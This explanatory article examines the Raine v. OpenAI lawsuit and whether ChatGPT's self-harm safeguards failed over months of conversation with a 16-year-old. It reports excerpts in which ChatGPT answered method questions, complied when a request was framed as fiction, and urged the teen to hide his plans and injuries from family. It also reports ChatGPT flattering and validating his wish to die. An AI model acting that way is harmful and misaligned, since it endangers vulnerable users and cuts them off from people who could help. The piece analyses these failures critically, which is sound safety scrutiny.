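# How ChatGPT's self-harm safeguards failed over months of conversation with Adam Raine

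## Adam Raine, ChatGPT and the lawsuit

Adam Raine, a high school student from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, at the age of 16. From September 2024 until his death, he used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, at first for schoolwork and later to talk about his state of mind, including thoughts of suicide. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his phone after he died. On 26 August 2025, they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The same day, the company acknowledged that parts of its model's safety training may degrade in long conversations.

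Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988 at any hour. For other countries, findahelpline.com lists local services.

Adam lived with his parents and three siblings. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the version of the lawsuit that Edelson PC filed for the family in October 2025, his parents describe a keen reader who loved basketball, had recently taken up martial arts and thought of becoming a doctor. Toward the end of his life, he lost his place on the school basketball team and, as a chronic illness got worse, moved to an online study program. His early questions to ChatGPT were about geometry, chemical formulas, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs, and in October 2024 he used it to study California's driving rules. By late fall he was writing to it about loneliness and anxiety. He had a paid ChatGPT Plus account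 and used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had launched in May 2024.

Both sides agree on that much. Suicide seldom has a single cause, and they disagree about whether ChatGPT was one of the causes of Raine's death.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The choice usually involves some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A turn is one user message and the reply to it.

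The model retains nothing about the user between turns, so each time the software gives it OpenAI's standing instructions, the user's earlier messages, the model's own earlier replies and the new message. Together these make up the context. By the hundredth turn, most of what shapes a reply is the conversation itself, much of which the model wrote. A new conversation starts with a nearly empty context, though ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts about a user and brings them into later conversations.

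The model's tendencies come from training, which ends before the user types anything. After a model has learned language, its developers give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and point people to help. They do this by adjusting the model's internal numbers to make such replies more probable, but they cannot guarantee them. The model is left with a tendency, perhaps a very strong one, rather than a list of forbidden answers to check, and the strength of that tendency can depend on the context.

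A model does not wear out as someone talks to it. Unless OpenAI updated it in between, GPT-4o was the same program at the hundredth turn of a conversation as at the first, working from a longer text. Adam's months of use also spanned more than one conversation. A long context affects the model only within a single chat, and one chat can affect the next only through memory or something like it.

A classifier is a program, separate from the chatbot, that takes a message or an image and returns a score, such as the probability that the message contains self-harm content. The company decides how to use the score. It can block a reply when the score is above some threshold, alert a person, or just store the score.

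### The protections OpenAI listed

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which describes ChatGPT's safeguards as a stack of layers and puts most of its emphasis on training. The company wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive, empathic language instead. It had also trained them to make crisis referrals, which direct the user to a helpline, a professional or a trusted person. Someone expressing suicidal intent would be referred to a national crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the UK or an international directory elsewhere.

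In addition to training the model, OpenAI used classifiers to automatically block replies that went against that training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. It also blocked generated images containing self-harm for all users. During very long sessions, ChatGPT suggested taking a break.

Refusal, empathy and referral all depend on safety training; OpenAI described the referral logic as built into the model's behavior. If a long context weakens the effect of that training, it could weaken all three together. Of the listed safeguards, only the classifiers are both separate from the model and able to stop a reply; break reminders cannot stop one. OpenAI conceded that the classifiers had sometimes failed to block content they should have blocked, usually because they underrated its severity. OpenAI also wrote that it had begun adding stronger protections for minors when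 it knows that the user is under 18, so a minor whose age it does not know would not get them.

When OpenAI detected a user planning to harm other people, it sent the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. The team could ban the account and, if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer the case to law enforcement. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, which it said was to respect users' privacy. It described no equivalent human review for people at risk of harming themselves.

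The list is from August 2025, more than four months after Adam's death and after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI gave a starting date only for the training. The list is therefore weak evidence that every layer existed in the same form while Adam was using ChatGPT.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The Raines filed their case in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), although another family had brought a similar suit against the chatbot company Character.AI the previous fall. Besides Altman, the defendants are three OpenAI corporate entities and unnamed employees and investors, whom the parents accuse of cutting safety testing short to release GPT-4o sooner.

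The amended complaint contains seven causes of action. The first two, for defective design and failure to warn, are strict product liability claims, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Two more make the same allegations as negligence claims, which require the parents to show a lack of reasonable care. The fifth is brought under California's Unfair Competition Law. The sixth, wrongful death, covers the family's own losses, such as funeral costs and the financial support Adam would have given as an adult. The last, a survival action, covers claims Adam could have brought had he lived. The parents want a jury trial, damages, and a court order requiring OpenAI to adopt safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

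In the October amendment, the parents also changed their allegation from recklessness to intentional misconduct. They now claim that OpenAI deliberately loosened its written rules on suicide and self-harm, once just before GPT-4o's launch and again two months before Adam died. Proof of intent would strengthen any case for punitive damages. If a company loosens a rule and trains or instructs its model to follow the looser version, unsafe replies could turn up as readily in a short conversation as in a long one, so the parents would not need to argue that the safeguards wore down over time.

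OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it.

### One case among many

By then other plaintiffs had also sued, and lawyers for seven of the cases asked the California courts to put theirs and *Raine* before a single judge. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. The order covers twelve cases, collectively named *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) put the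 number at thirteen, perhaps because it included a case that Murphy had left out over a problem with notice.

Coordination brings suits from several counties to one court, which can deal with their common questions of law and fact together, though the cases remain separate. The Raines had sued first, but they now had to wait because Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned. During the stay, nobody could file discovery motions (requests for the court to settle disputes over evidence) or continue contesting whether the complaints were legally sufficient.

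The group has since grown. It had 19 suits when the court appointed one of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. On 1 December 2026 there were 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

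The strict-liability claims depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because strict liability applies to products. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a software-based service. If the court agrees, those claims may fail, but ordinary negligence claims would remain. Earlier rulings differ, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. In 2023, a California judge dismissed a design claim against Meta, reasoning that Facebook is more like a service. The federal judge in the Character.AI case treated that company's chatbot as a product because the family had aimed its claims at specific design features. Another federal court, in litigation over teenagers and social media, assessed each of the platforms' functions separately.

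That feature-by-feature approach makes the engineering matter in court. A plaintiff who blames the design has to say what was wrong with it. This is harder for a language model than for most products because no programmer wrote the reply that did the harm. National Law Review notes that evidence from the companies and expert analysis may reveal which further safeguards are feasible. A failure-to-warn claim raises the related issue of what OpenAI knew, and when, about the reliability of its safeguards in long conversations.

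Some of the litigation is outside the coordinated proceeding. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). That case can now go ahead alongside the state ones. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI deceptively promised safety, particularly to parents, without grounds. The states also allege that users can easily get around some of the guardrails.

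The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, filed one of the private suits of the same week. In a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents the family, he attributes the harm to a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months. The allegations are still only one side's account. If they are true, they describe a failure that came a year after Adam's death and did not require an enormous volume of chat.

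### Did the safeguards wear down?

OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The Raines deny that the failure was a glitch and blame deliberate design choices. Each explanation suits the party offering it, so neither establishes whether safeguards that once worked for Adam later became less effective.

Erosion here means that the same kind of message becomes more likely to get an unsafe reply as the conversation grows longer. It is easy to confuse with exposure, where the chance of failure per message stays the same and the user simply sends more messages. Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply to one relevant message in a thousand, and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in *n* messages is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% for ten messages and about 63% for a thousand. A heavy user of such a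 system would probably see it fail eventually, even though its safeguards never weakened.

The failure may also have had other causes. OpenAI's rules may have required the model to continue conversations that it should have ended. The classifiers may have detected the danger, but with no part of the system acting on their scores. Memory may have carried the tone of one chat into the next, or the model may have accepted an innocent explanation for a request that it would otherwise have refused.

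These explanations would produce somewhat different patterns. With erosion, replies should be worse late in a chat than early in the same chat, and should largely recover when a new one begins. With a change in the rules, replies should change around a particular date, whatever the length of the conversation. With exposure alone, failures should occur roughly in proportion to the number of relevant messages. These patterns are hard to identify in Adam's case because his own messages also changed in content and urgency over those months, so a worse reply in April than in December is not by itself evidence of erosion.

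## What the chat excerpts show from September 2024 to April 2025

Almost everything the public knows about Adam's conversations comes from excerpts that his parents' lawyers chose. Matthew Raine (2025) told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he and his wife had no idea their son was suicidal, and that at first they were not sure whether he had meant to die. When they got into his phone about a week later, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media, but they found the ChatGPT logs. In the amended complaint, Edelson PC quotes some exchanges, cuts others short and summarizes many more. The quotations are evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, while the summaries are the parents' allegations.

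### Schoolwork and loneliness, autumn 2024

The excerpts from September and October contain nothing for a safeguard to catch. Adam asked how hard it was to get into various universities, what the weather was like on campus, whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine, and whether neuroscience was the same as psychology. He also had ChatGPT explain politics, sometimes as if he were five. His parents allege that it flattered his curiosity and kept offering to continue, which led him to turn to it for more and more things.

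In late fall, Adam asked why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. He wrote that his dog and his grandmother had recently died and that he felt nothing. ChatGPT replied that numbness after a loss can be the brain's way of protecting itself, and offered to help him think of ways to remember his dog and grandmother. When he called life meaningless, it described absurdism and existential nihilism and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that he loved his family, lived for them and wanted to see how their lives turned out.

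The parents object that ChatGPT never referred him to anyone else, such as a mental health professional, during these weeks. Individually, the replies are not alarming, and a patient friend might have written something similar. None of the messages quoted from this period mentions suicide, and OpenAI describes its crisis referrals as a response to suicidal intent. The lack of referrals may be a fair criticism of how OpenAI designed ChatGPT to handle a lonely teenager, but it is not a sign that an existing safeguard had stopped working.

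### The first mention of suicide, December 2024

In December, Adam wrote that his anxiety got very bad and that, although he never acted on intrusive thoughts, he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT acknowledged how hard this was to share and told him that he was not alone, that he had no reason to feel ashamed, and that many anxious people take comfort in imagining a way out. The reply as quoted does not refer him to crisis support. His parents argue that Adam's message should have set off every safety protocol OpenAI had.

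The quotation may be incomplete. It begins with the word "First" and stops after three sentences, so a second part could have followed, possibly with a referral. The lawyers usually mark omissions with dots and put none here, but that doesn't prove the quotation is complete. Tuquero (2025), who reported on portions of the transcripts for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that one reply from March was 384 words long. The complaint's passage from that reply has 39 words and no dots at either end.

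It is also debatable whether OpenAI's training called for a referral at this point, since Adam had described a thought that calmed him and said he did not act on such thoughts. A cautious person would probably have suggested talking to someone anyway. If ChatGPT did not, its handling of suicidal thoughts was weak months before the crisis, when, by his parents' account, Adam was using it for less than an hour a day.

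### Questions about methods, from January 2025

Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him by January. They describe a recurring pattern in which Adam asked a question, ChatGPT answered in detail, sometimes adding "perfunctory" crisis resources, and Adam then asked for more. If that is right, ChatGPT sometimes referred him to crisis resources even when it failed to refuse his questions.

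The complaint quotes no exchange that it dates to January or February, so a reader cannot tell how often the crisis resources appeared, whether ChatGPT ever refused outright, or whether Adam's first question of this kind got a safer answer than the later ones. The gap includes 12 February, the date of the second rule change that the parents blame, so the excerpts do not show how ChatGPT replied just before and just after it.

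### Attempts and disclosures, March to early April

The record is much fuller from 10 March, when Adam asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. It answered that he was describing suicidal ideation, meaning persistent thoughts of suicide. After he disclosed that he had made preparations several times, it called this active ideation and told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. ChatGPT had described the danger accurately, so its later failures can't be explained by an inability to recognize what Adam was telling it.

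His messages then became explicit, and in several he said he would act that night. His parents write that ChatGPT responded to each of these by gently suggesting that he reach out for help, then carried on the conversation. They mean this as a criticism, but by their own account ChatGPT was still consistently offering some form of referral after months of use.

According to the complaint, on 21 March ChatGPT answered one question about methods, resisted the next and gave crisis resources, then complied when Adam presented the request as fiction, an explanation it had offered him earlier. The complaint describes the resistance only in a short bracketed note, so the wording and firmness of ChatGPT's reply are unknown.

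Early the next morning, Adam told ChatGPT that he had attempted suicide. His parents allege that he had followed ChatGPT's instructions. ChatGPT told him not to think badly of himself and described the attempt almost respectfully. When he wrote that nobody else knew, it thanked him for his trust. In the quoted parts of these replies, ChatGPT did not urge him to tell anyone.

He reported another attempt on 24 March and sent a photograph of an injury. ChatGPT wrote that it was sorry and offered to stay with him. When he asked whether people would notice the injury, ChatGPT suggested how to hide it. He later wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the injury and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT treated this as confirming his worst fears and assured him that he was not invisible to it.

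On 27 March, after Adam's third attempt, ChatGPT warned him that he was in serious danger even if he felt fine, and his parents acknowledge that it suggested medical attention. Hours later, after he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT said it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. Adam then wrote that he wanted someone at home to find a sign of his plans and stop him. ChatGPT urged him to keep it out of sight and proposed that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. It also offered to help him work out whom he might safely talk to, or to keep the matter between them.

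That exchange is among the most serious failures in the excerpts because Adam was describing a way for his family to intervene. It happened on the same day as one of the clearer safety warnings.

On 4 April he sent photographs of new injuries from what the complaint counts as a fourth suicide attempt. ChatGPT gave first-aid advice. When he played the injuries down, it began discussing his depression instead of pressing him to get emergency help. He sent another photograph and asked whether a professional should look at the injuries, and it suggested that he seek medical attention.

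### The last days

The parents allege that on 6 April ChatGPT discussed Adam's plans for his death as if they were art or fiction, and praised them, and that the next day it validated his thoughts about when to die. The quoted replies from these two days contain no referral and no attempt to change his mind.

Adam also told ChatGPT that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. It replied that this did not mean he owed them survival, and offered to help him write them a letter. The complaint's opening summary dates this exchange to five days before his death, but its detailed chronology dates it to the early hours of 10 April, the day before he died. The discrepancy hardly affects how bad the reply was, but it would matter for a timeline of the replies.

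On Adam's last night, according to the complaint, ChatGPT advised him how to avoid waking his parents. At 4:33 a.m. on 11 April, he sent it a photograph of his preparations. ChatGPT gave a technical assessment, offered to help improve them, and said they could talk about whatever lay behind the question. He then made his purpose clear, and ChatGPT replied that it knew what he was asking.

The complaint quotes that final reply three times, cut differently each time. In the opening summary, the passage ends with ChatGPT presenting his wish to die as understandable and his own. The version in the chronology adds that Adam had earlier named a date months ahead. Only the third version, in the part about OpenAI's rules, shows that ChatGPT made some attempt to slow him down. It includes an appeal to talk "before you lean into anything final" and a question about what he was feeling at that moment.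 None of the three contains a crisis referral, and the appeal came after ChatGPT had given the technical help.

The mention of a later date shows that earlier messages or facts stored in memory affected the reply. The date may also have made the danger look less immediate, but the excerpt isn't enough to establish that.

### Do the excerpts show a decline?

In an August 2025 post quoted in the complaint, OpenAI illustrated the problem with a user who first mentions suicidal intent and correctly gets a hotline, but many messages later gets an answer that goes against the safeguards. Adam's excerpts do not follow that order. The December reply, as quoted, contains no referral, whereas in March, by his parents' own account, ChatGPT met every explicit statement of intent with some suggestion to seek help. But this comparison is a poor test of whether the safeguards weakened, because the messages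 were so different. A statement of intent to die tonight calls for a referral much more obviously than a remark about a calming thought. The training could have become considerably less effective between December and March and still produced more referrals in March.

A better comparison would use similar messages. Adam disclosed physical harm on three dates. ChatGPT responded with advice on concealment on 24 March, a warning and a suggestion of medical care on 27 March, and first aid advice and another suggestion of medical care on 4 April. If anything, the responses improved, which we would not expect if safety were steadily declining. But three cases are very few, and Adam was asking different things. On 24 March he wanted to know whether anyone would notice, while on 4 April he asked whether he needed care.

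On 21 March, ChatGPT resisted in one turn and complied in the next. The conversation had barely grown in between, but the content of Adam's last message had changed, so length alone cannot explain the switch. Length could still have contributed if a long, intimate conversation made the model more likely to accept an explanation that it would have rejected in a new chat. The excerpts include no matching request from a new chat that would let us check this.

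ChatGPT's replies did get worse in some ways. The validation in early April went well beyond that of December, and from late March ChatGPT was discouraging Adam from seeking help at home. Erosion of the safeguards could produce this pattern, but so could sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Even if the safeguards had not weakened over time, a model that agreed with Adam to the same degree throughout would write darker replies as his messages grew darker.

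Raine's parents put little weight on the erosion of safeguards over long conversations. They concede that it is an issue with ChatGPT but call OpenAI's emphasis on it "a distraction" from the decision to remove a firm rule against engaging on self-harm. They also allege that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange. If the logs confirm this, many of the failures had nothing to do with conversation length. However, the complaint does not specify how many times this happened, or whether a first exchange means the start of a chat or the first time a subject came up.

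The excerpts generally don't show where one chat ended and another began. They have dates but no turn numbers, so a reply from April could have come in the third turn of a new chat or the eightieth turn of an old one. ChatGPT's memory feature complicates this further, since OpenAI had turned it on by default and Adam left it on.

### How much Adam used ChatGPT

Adam's use of ChatGPT grew a great deal, though the complaint's several measures of it do not obviously agree. All the figures below come from his parents' side.

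| What the figure counts | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| "Chats" per day | A few dozen, rising to more than 300 | January to April 2025 |
| Messages Adam sent in a single day | More than 300 | His final weeks |
| Messages he and ChatGPT exchanged per day | More than 650 | Not dated |
| Time spent per day | Under one hour, rising to nearly four | December 2024 to March 2025 |

The first three figures may describe the same thing. If Adam sent 325 messages in a day and ChatGPT answered each one, they exchanged 650, and "chats" would mean turns rather than separate conversations. The complaint's average of 3.7 hours per day by March makes this more plausible. It would leave about 44 seconds for each of 300 chats, which is reasonable for single turns but too short for whole conversations.

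A more important ambiguity is whether 300 a day was typical or a peak. One passage gives more than 300 chats "per day by April", while another gives more than 300 messages in a single day. If Adam kept up that rate, he would have sent over 3,000 messages in April alone, but the total could be far lower if it was one exceptional day.

The parents allege that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold between January and April. If the safeguards had failed at a constant rate, the expected number of unsafe replies to these messages would also have grown tenfold. A cluster of terrible replies in March and April would therefore be expected whether the safeguards weakened or only the number of messages grew.

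The complaint does not give the number of turns in each conversation, which would help in assessing how safeguards weakened over a long chat. Three hundred turns could be one long chat or thirty chats of ten turns each. The other details do not help much. According to the complaint, sessions often ran past 2 a.m., and 67% of Adam's conversations included mental health themes, which suggests that he was still using ChatGPT for other things.

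The parents attribute the growth in Adam's use of ChatGPT to the February change in its rules, after which they say his use "skyrocketed". The timing is consistent with that, but Adam's distress was also deepening, and someone awake at night and confiding in a chatbot may use it more whatever its rules are. The figures for time spent cover only December and March, so they don't show whether the rise began before February.

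### OpenAI's answer

The public first learned what was in OpenAI's filing of 25 November 2025 from journalists, and the filing was not yet on the court's website when Gizmodo covered it. OpenAI based its denial of responsibility on a full reading of the chat history. According to the company's lawyers, ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025).

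OpenAI's lawyers also argued that the danger predated ChatGPT, writing that Adam had told the chatbot he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The parents' complaint supports part of this. It quotes him writing in April that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI added that he had reported getting detailed information about suicide from other sources, including another AI platform and a website. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), he also told ChatGPT in the days and weeks before he died that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including people he trusted. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that, by his account, those people had ignored him.

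OpenAI's defense also cites its terms of use. According to Gizmodo, the company argued that Adam needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT and that its rules prohibited both using it for suicide or self-harm and getting around its safety measures. The Decoder reported that OpenAI says he got around those measures repeatedly.

These arguments may matter in court, but most of them do not bear on whether the safeguards worked. A long history of suicidal thoughts is relevant to what caused the death, but it does not make an unsafe reply safe. Crisis safeguards are meant to protect people with such a history and people who feel that others have ignored them, among others. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to users who express suicidal intent, so the company evidently expected some of them to use it despite the ban in its rules. The parents allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam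 was 16.

The 100 referrals are more relevant. They are strong evidence against any claim that the safeguards were absent, and they fit the parents' description of March. But the total doesn't show how often ChatGPT made a referral when one was needed. A hundred would be a good record if 110 messages called for a referral, but a bad one if 1,000 did. The press accounts also don't give the referrals' dates. If the referrals were concentrated in the winter and thinned out by April, that would suggest the safeguards eroded, while referrals that kept pace with Adam's messages would count against erosion.

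A count of this kind also would not distinguish a reply that gave a helpline number and refused to go further from one that gave the same number alongside the information Adam had asked for. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's online safety, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation does not interrupt the harmful engagement.

One of the family's lawyers called OpenAI's defense "disturbing", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Eli Wade-Scott of Edelson PC, who also represents the family, told Tuquero that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability. Wade-Scott said that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to, that it had given him instructions and "a last pep talk", and that GPT-4o "relentlessly validated" what he wrote. The Decoder reported that the family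 and Jay Edelson, another of their lawyers, accuse OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns about its flattery and its safety.

This reply does not contradict the claim that ChatGPT pointed Adam to help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, because the two sides are largely describing different parts of the same conversations. ChatGPT could have made those referrals and also, at other times or even in the same replies, given him information and encouragement that put him in greater danger.

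### The dispute over the record

On the day of the filing, OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. It did not claim in that post that the quotations were false. OpenAI said it had supplied the context in its answer, which included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances, and had given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. On 17 December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI similarly asked readers to reserve judgment on all the cases, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

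OpenAI's objection that the excerpts are selective has merit, but it applies to some conclusions much more than others. A single authentic excerpt proves that ChatGPT could give a particular unsafe reply to a 16-year-old in crisis, however many good replies it gave elsewhere. Context could still affect how an excerpt reads, as the three versions of the final reply show, but it is hard to imagine context that would make it acceptable to advise a suicidal teenager to hide his plans from his family.

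Selected excerpts are much weaker evidence of how often ChatGPT failed or whether that changed over time. The parents' lawyers had a strong incentive to choose the worst replies, which would tend to come from the weeks when Adam's messages were most desperate. The number of quoted failures would therefore rise steeply toward April even if the chance of an unsafe reply had stayed the same. OpenAI's total has the opposite bias because it counts only the times ChatGPT did something protective.

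The full logs would supply the replies that neither side quoted, the complete text of those the complaint shortened, and the number of messages that called for a referral or a refusal. If the logs also marked where each chat began and ended, researchers could test directly whether the safeguards weakened as a chat went on. Graders should not know the date or position of each message, because knowing that Adam died may lead them to judge the later replies more harshly.

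Adam's messages changed as his conversations grew longer, so even complete logs would not show how much each change affected ChatGPT's replies. Researchers could test this by giving the same version of GPT-4o one of his messages many times on its own, then many times with the conversation that preceded it, and comparing how often the replies were unsafe. To separate length from content, they would also need to run the message repeatedly after an equally long conversation about something harmless, such as his homework. An exact reconstruction would require OpenAI's standing instructions from the day he sent the message and whatever ChatGPT had stored in memory, either of which might be missing from Adam's phone.

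## What the automated self-harm scores recorded

The lawyers chose the excerpts in the complaint, but the complaint also gives totals for Adam's whole account: how many messages a classifier flagged for self-harm, how high they scored and how quickly the flags increased. Totals are harder to cherry-pick than quotations, but these mostly measure what the messages contained, not how well ChatGPT handled them, and it is unclear when they were computed.

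### How a score becomes a flag

A moderation classifier scores each message or image on its own, in several categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. A high self-harm score means the item probably contains self-harm content, not that the sender will probably come to harm. A school essay on suicide prevention might therefore score fairly high, while a short goodbye from someone in great danger might score close to zero.

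To use the scores, a company has to choose a threshold. A message that scores 60% is flagged at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. Lowering the threshold flags more of the dangerous messages, but also more of the essays.

A flag has no effect until other software or a person acts on it. In *New feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum for outside developers, the writer complained that the company's software could return moderation scores for both the user's input and the model's output but would not stop flagged input from reaching the model.

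### The figures in the complaint

According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The lawyers also counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT.

If 181 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 50%, the other 196 scored 50% or less. So the threshold for a flag must have been below 50%, at least for some kinds of self-harm content, and many of the flagged messages received doubtful scores. The 23 highest-scoring messages are much stronger evidence of visible danger.

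The weekly figures do not fit the total very well. If flags had climbed steadily from 2.5 a week to 20 over the roughly 19 weeks from the start of December to 11 April, they would have added up to a little over 200. To reach 377 on a steady climb, the April figure would have to be about 37 a week. "Over 20" could mean 37, but that seems unlikely. Perhaps the flags peaked in March, or the total includes ChatGPT's replies while the weekly figures cover only Adam's messages. The complaint does not specify whose messages the classifier flagged.

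The parents stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as their son did, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a good reply can raise the count as much as a terrible one. ChatGPT's replies could run to hundreds of words, and the full name of the 988 line, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, contains the word. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reported that an analysis of Adam's account data, which the family's attorneys had given to The Washington Post, found 74 warnings against suicide. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 also includes suggestions to contact trusted people, which may explain the difference.

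The parents allege that the photograph Adam sent on his last night scored 0% for self-harm risk. They also allege that OpenAI's image recognition had correctly identified injuries in his earlier photographs, but they give no scores for those, so they may be describing ChatGPT's replies rather than a classifier's output. As the complaint describes it, the last photograph showed no injury. Its meaning depended on months of earlier messages, which a classifier that processes a single image has no access to.

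### Did OpenAI have these scores at the time?

The lawyers write that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's crisis "in real-time" and analyzed every message and image. If so, the company's computers held a record of his worsening state while he was still alive. But in the same passage, the lawyers introduce the figures as "the following analysis", and they switch to the conditional when they discuss patterns across whole conversations. They write that conversation-level analysis of Adam's chats "would have revealed" warning signs, which suggests that they do not think OpenAI did that analysis.

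There is good reason to suspect that the plaintiffs' side produced the scores after Adam's death. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the same figures from the original complaint of 26 August 2025, which was filed before the lawyers could demand OpenAI's internal records through the lawsuit. They did have the chats and access to the Moderation API, the tool to which they attribute the 0% score. OpenAI described this tool as free and open to anyone in a letter posted on Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website. A person with Adam's logs could have run every message through it, and could have counted the mentions of suicide without a classifier.

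OpenAI has said that it used classifiers to block unsafe replies automatically, which requires scoring them first. Some live scoring therefore probably took place, although the company did not say when it began. It is less likely that anyone was looking at the scores. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that in the spring of 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm.

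Most likely, the plaintiffs produced the published numbers by running the public tool themselves, and OpenAI's internal classifiers produced separate scores that nobody outside the company has seen. The public record does not confirm this, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal.

When the scores were computed matters to the case. If they were stored at the time, OpenAI had a warning and failed to act on it. If they were computed later, they show only that a warning was available to anyone who ran the tool, which supports a claim of carelessness better than a claim that OpenAI knew of the danger. Later scores might also differ from those OpenAI would have obtained in April, if the public tool changed in between or never matched the internal one.

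### Scoring messages and judging conversations

Suppose, for illustration, that a company acts only on messages scoring 90% or more. A user sends eight messages over one week, which score 20%, 35%, 30%, 45%, 50%, 40%, 55% and 60%. None reaches the threshold, so the company takes no action.

Suppose the software also adds up each user's scores over the past seven days and acts when the total reaches 3. After seven messages the total is 2.75, and the eighth takes it to 3.35. If the scores are accurate probabilities, this total is the expected number of messages with self-harm content. One could then be fairly confident that there were several such messages, even without being sure about any one of them.

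A running total would flag the heaviest users because of volume alone. Three thousand messages about geometry, each scoring 0.1%, also add up to 3. The software could ignore very low scores, but it still couldn't distinguish a novelist from a person in danger, or detect that someone had called a therapist at the end of the week. A program or a person would have to read the messages together to do that.

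The parents allege that OpenAI's technology could already do this, by examining whole sessions for rising distress, isolation, farewells and explicit plans. They cite nothing to support this in that passage. But in August 2025, OpenAI said it was still researching how to get the model to respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose Stanford lab tested the newer GPT-5 that October, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

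But if the complaint's scores are right, a simpler system could have detected the risk to Adam, because 23 messages would have crossed even a strict threshold of 90%. Just counting those messages live would have given ample reason to respond, however the last photograph was scored.

The parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of Adam's conversations. They contrast this with ChatGPT's refusals to reproduce a copyrighted book and to provide a picture of a famous person when Adam asked for one. These refusals show that OpenAI could withhold some outputs, but they aren't examples of ending a conversation. After the second refusal, ChatGPT invited Adam to ask for something else.

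### More flags or just more messages?

The number of flagged messages from Adam rose from two or three a week to more than 20. The flags record what he wrote, so they could have increased even if ChatGPT's safeguards were working perfectly. The complaint contains no ratings of ChatGPT's replies, so its figures cannot show whether the safeguards weakened over time.

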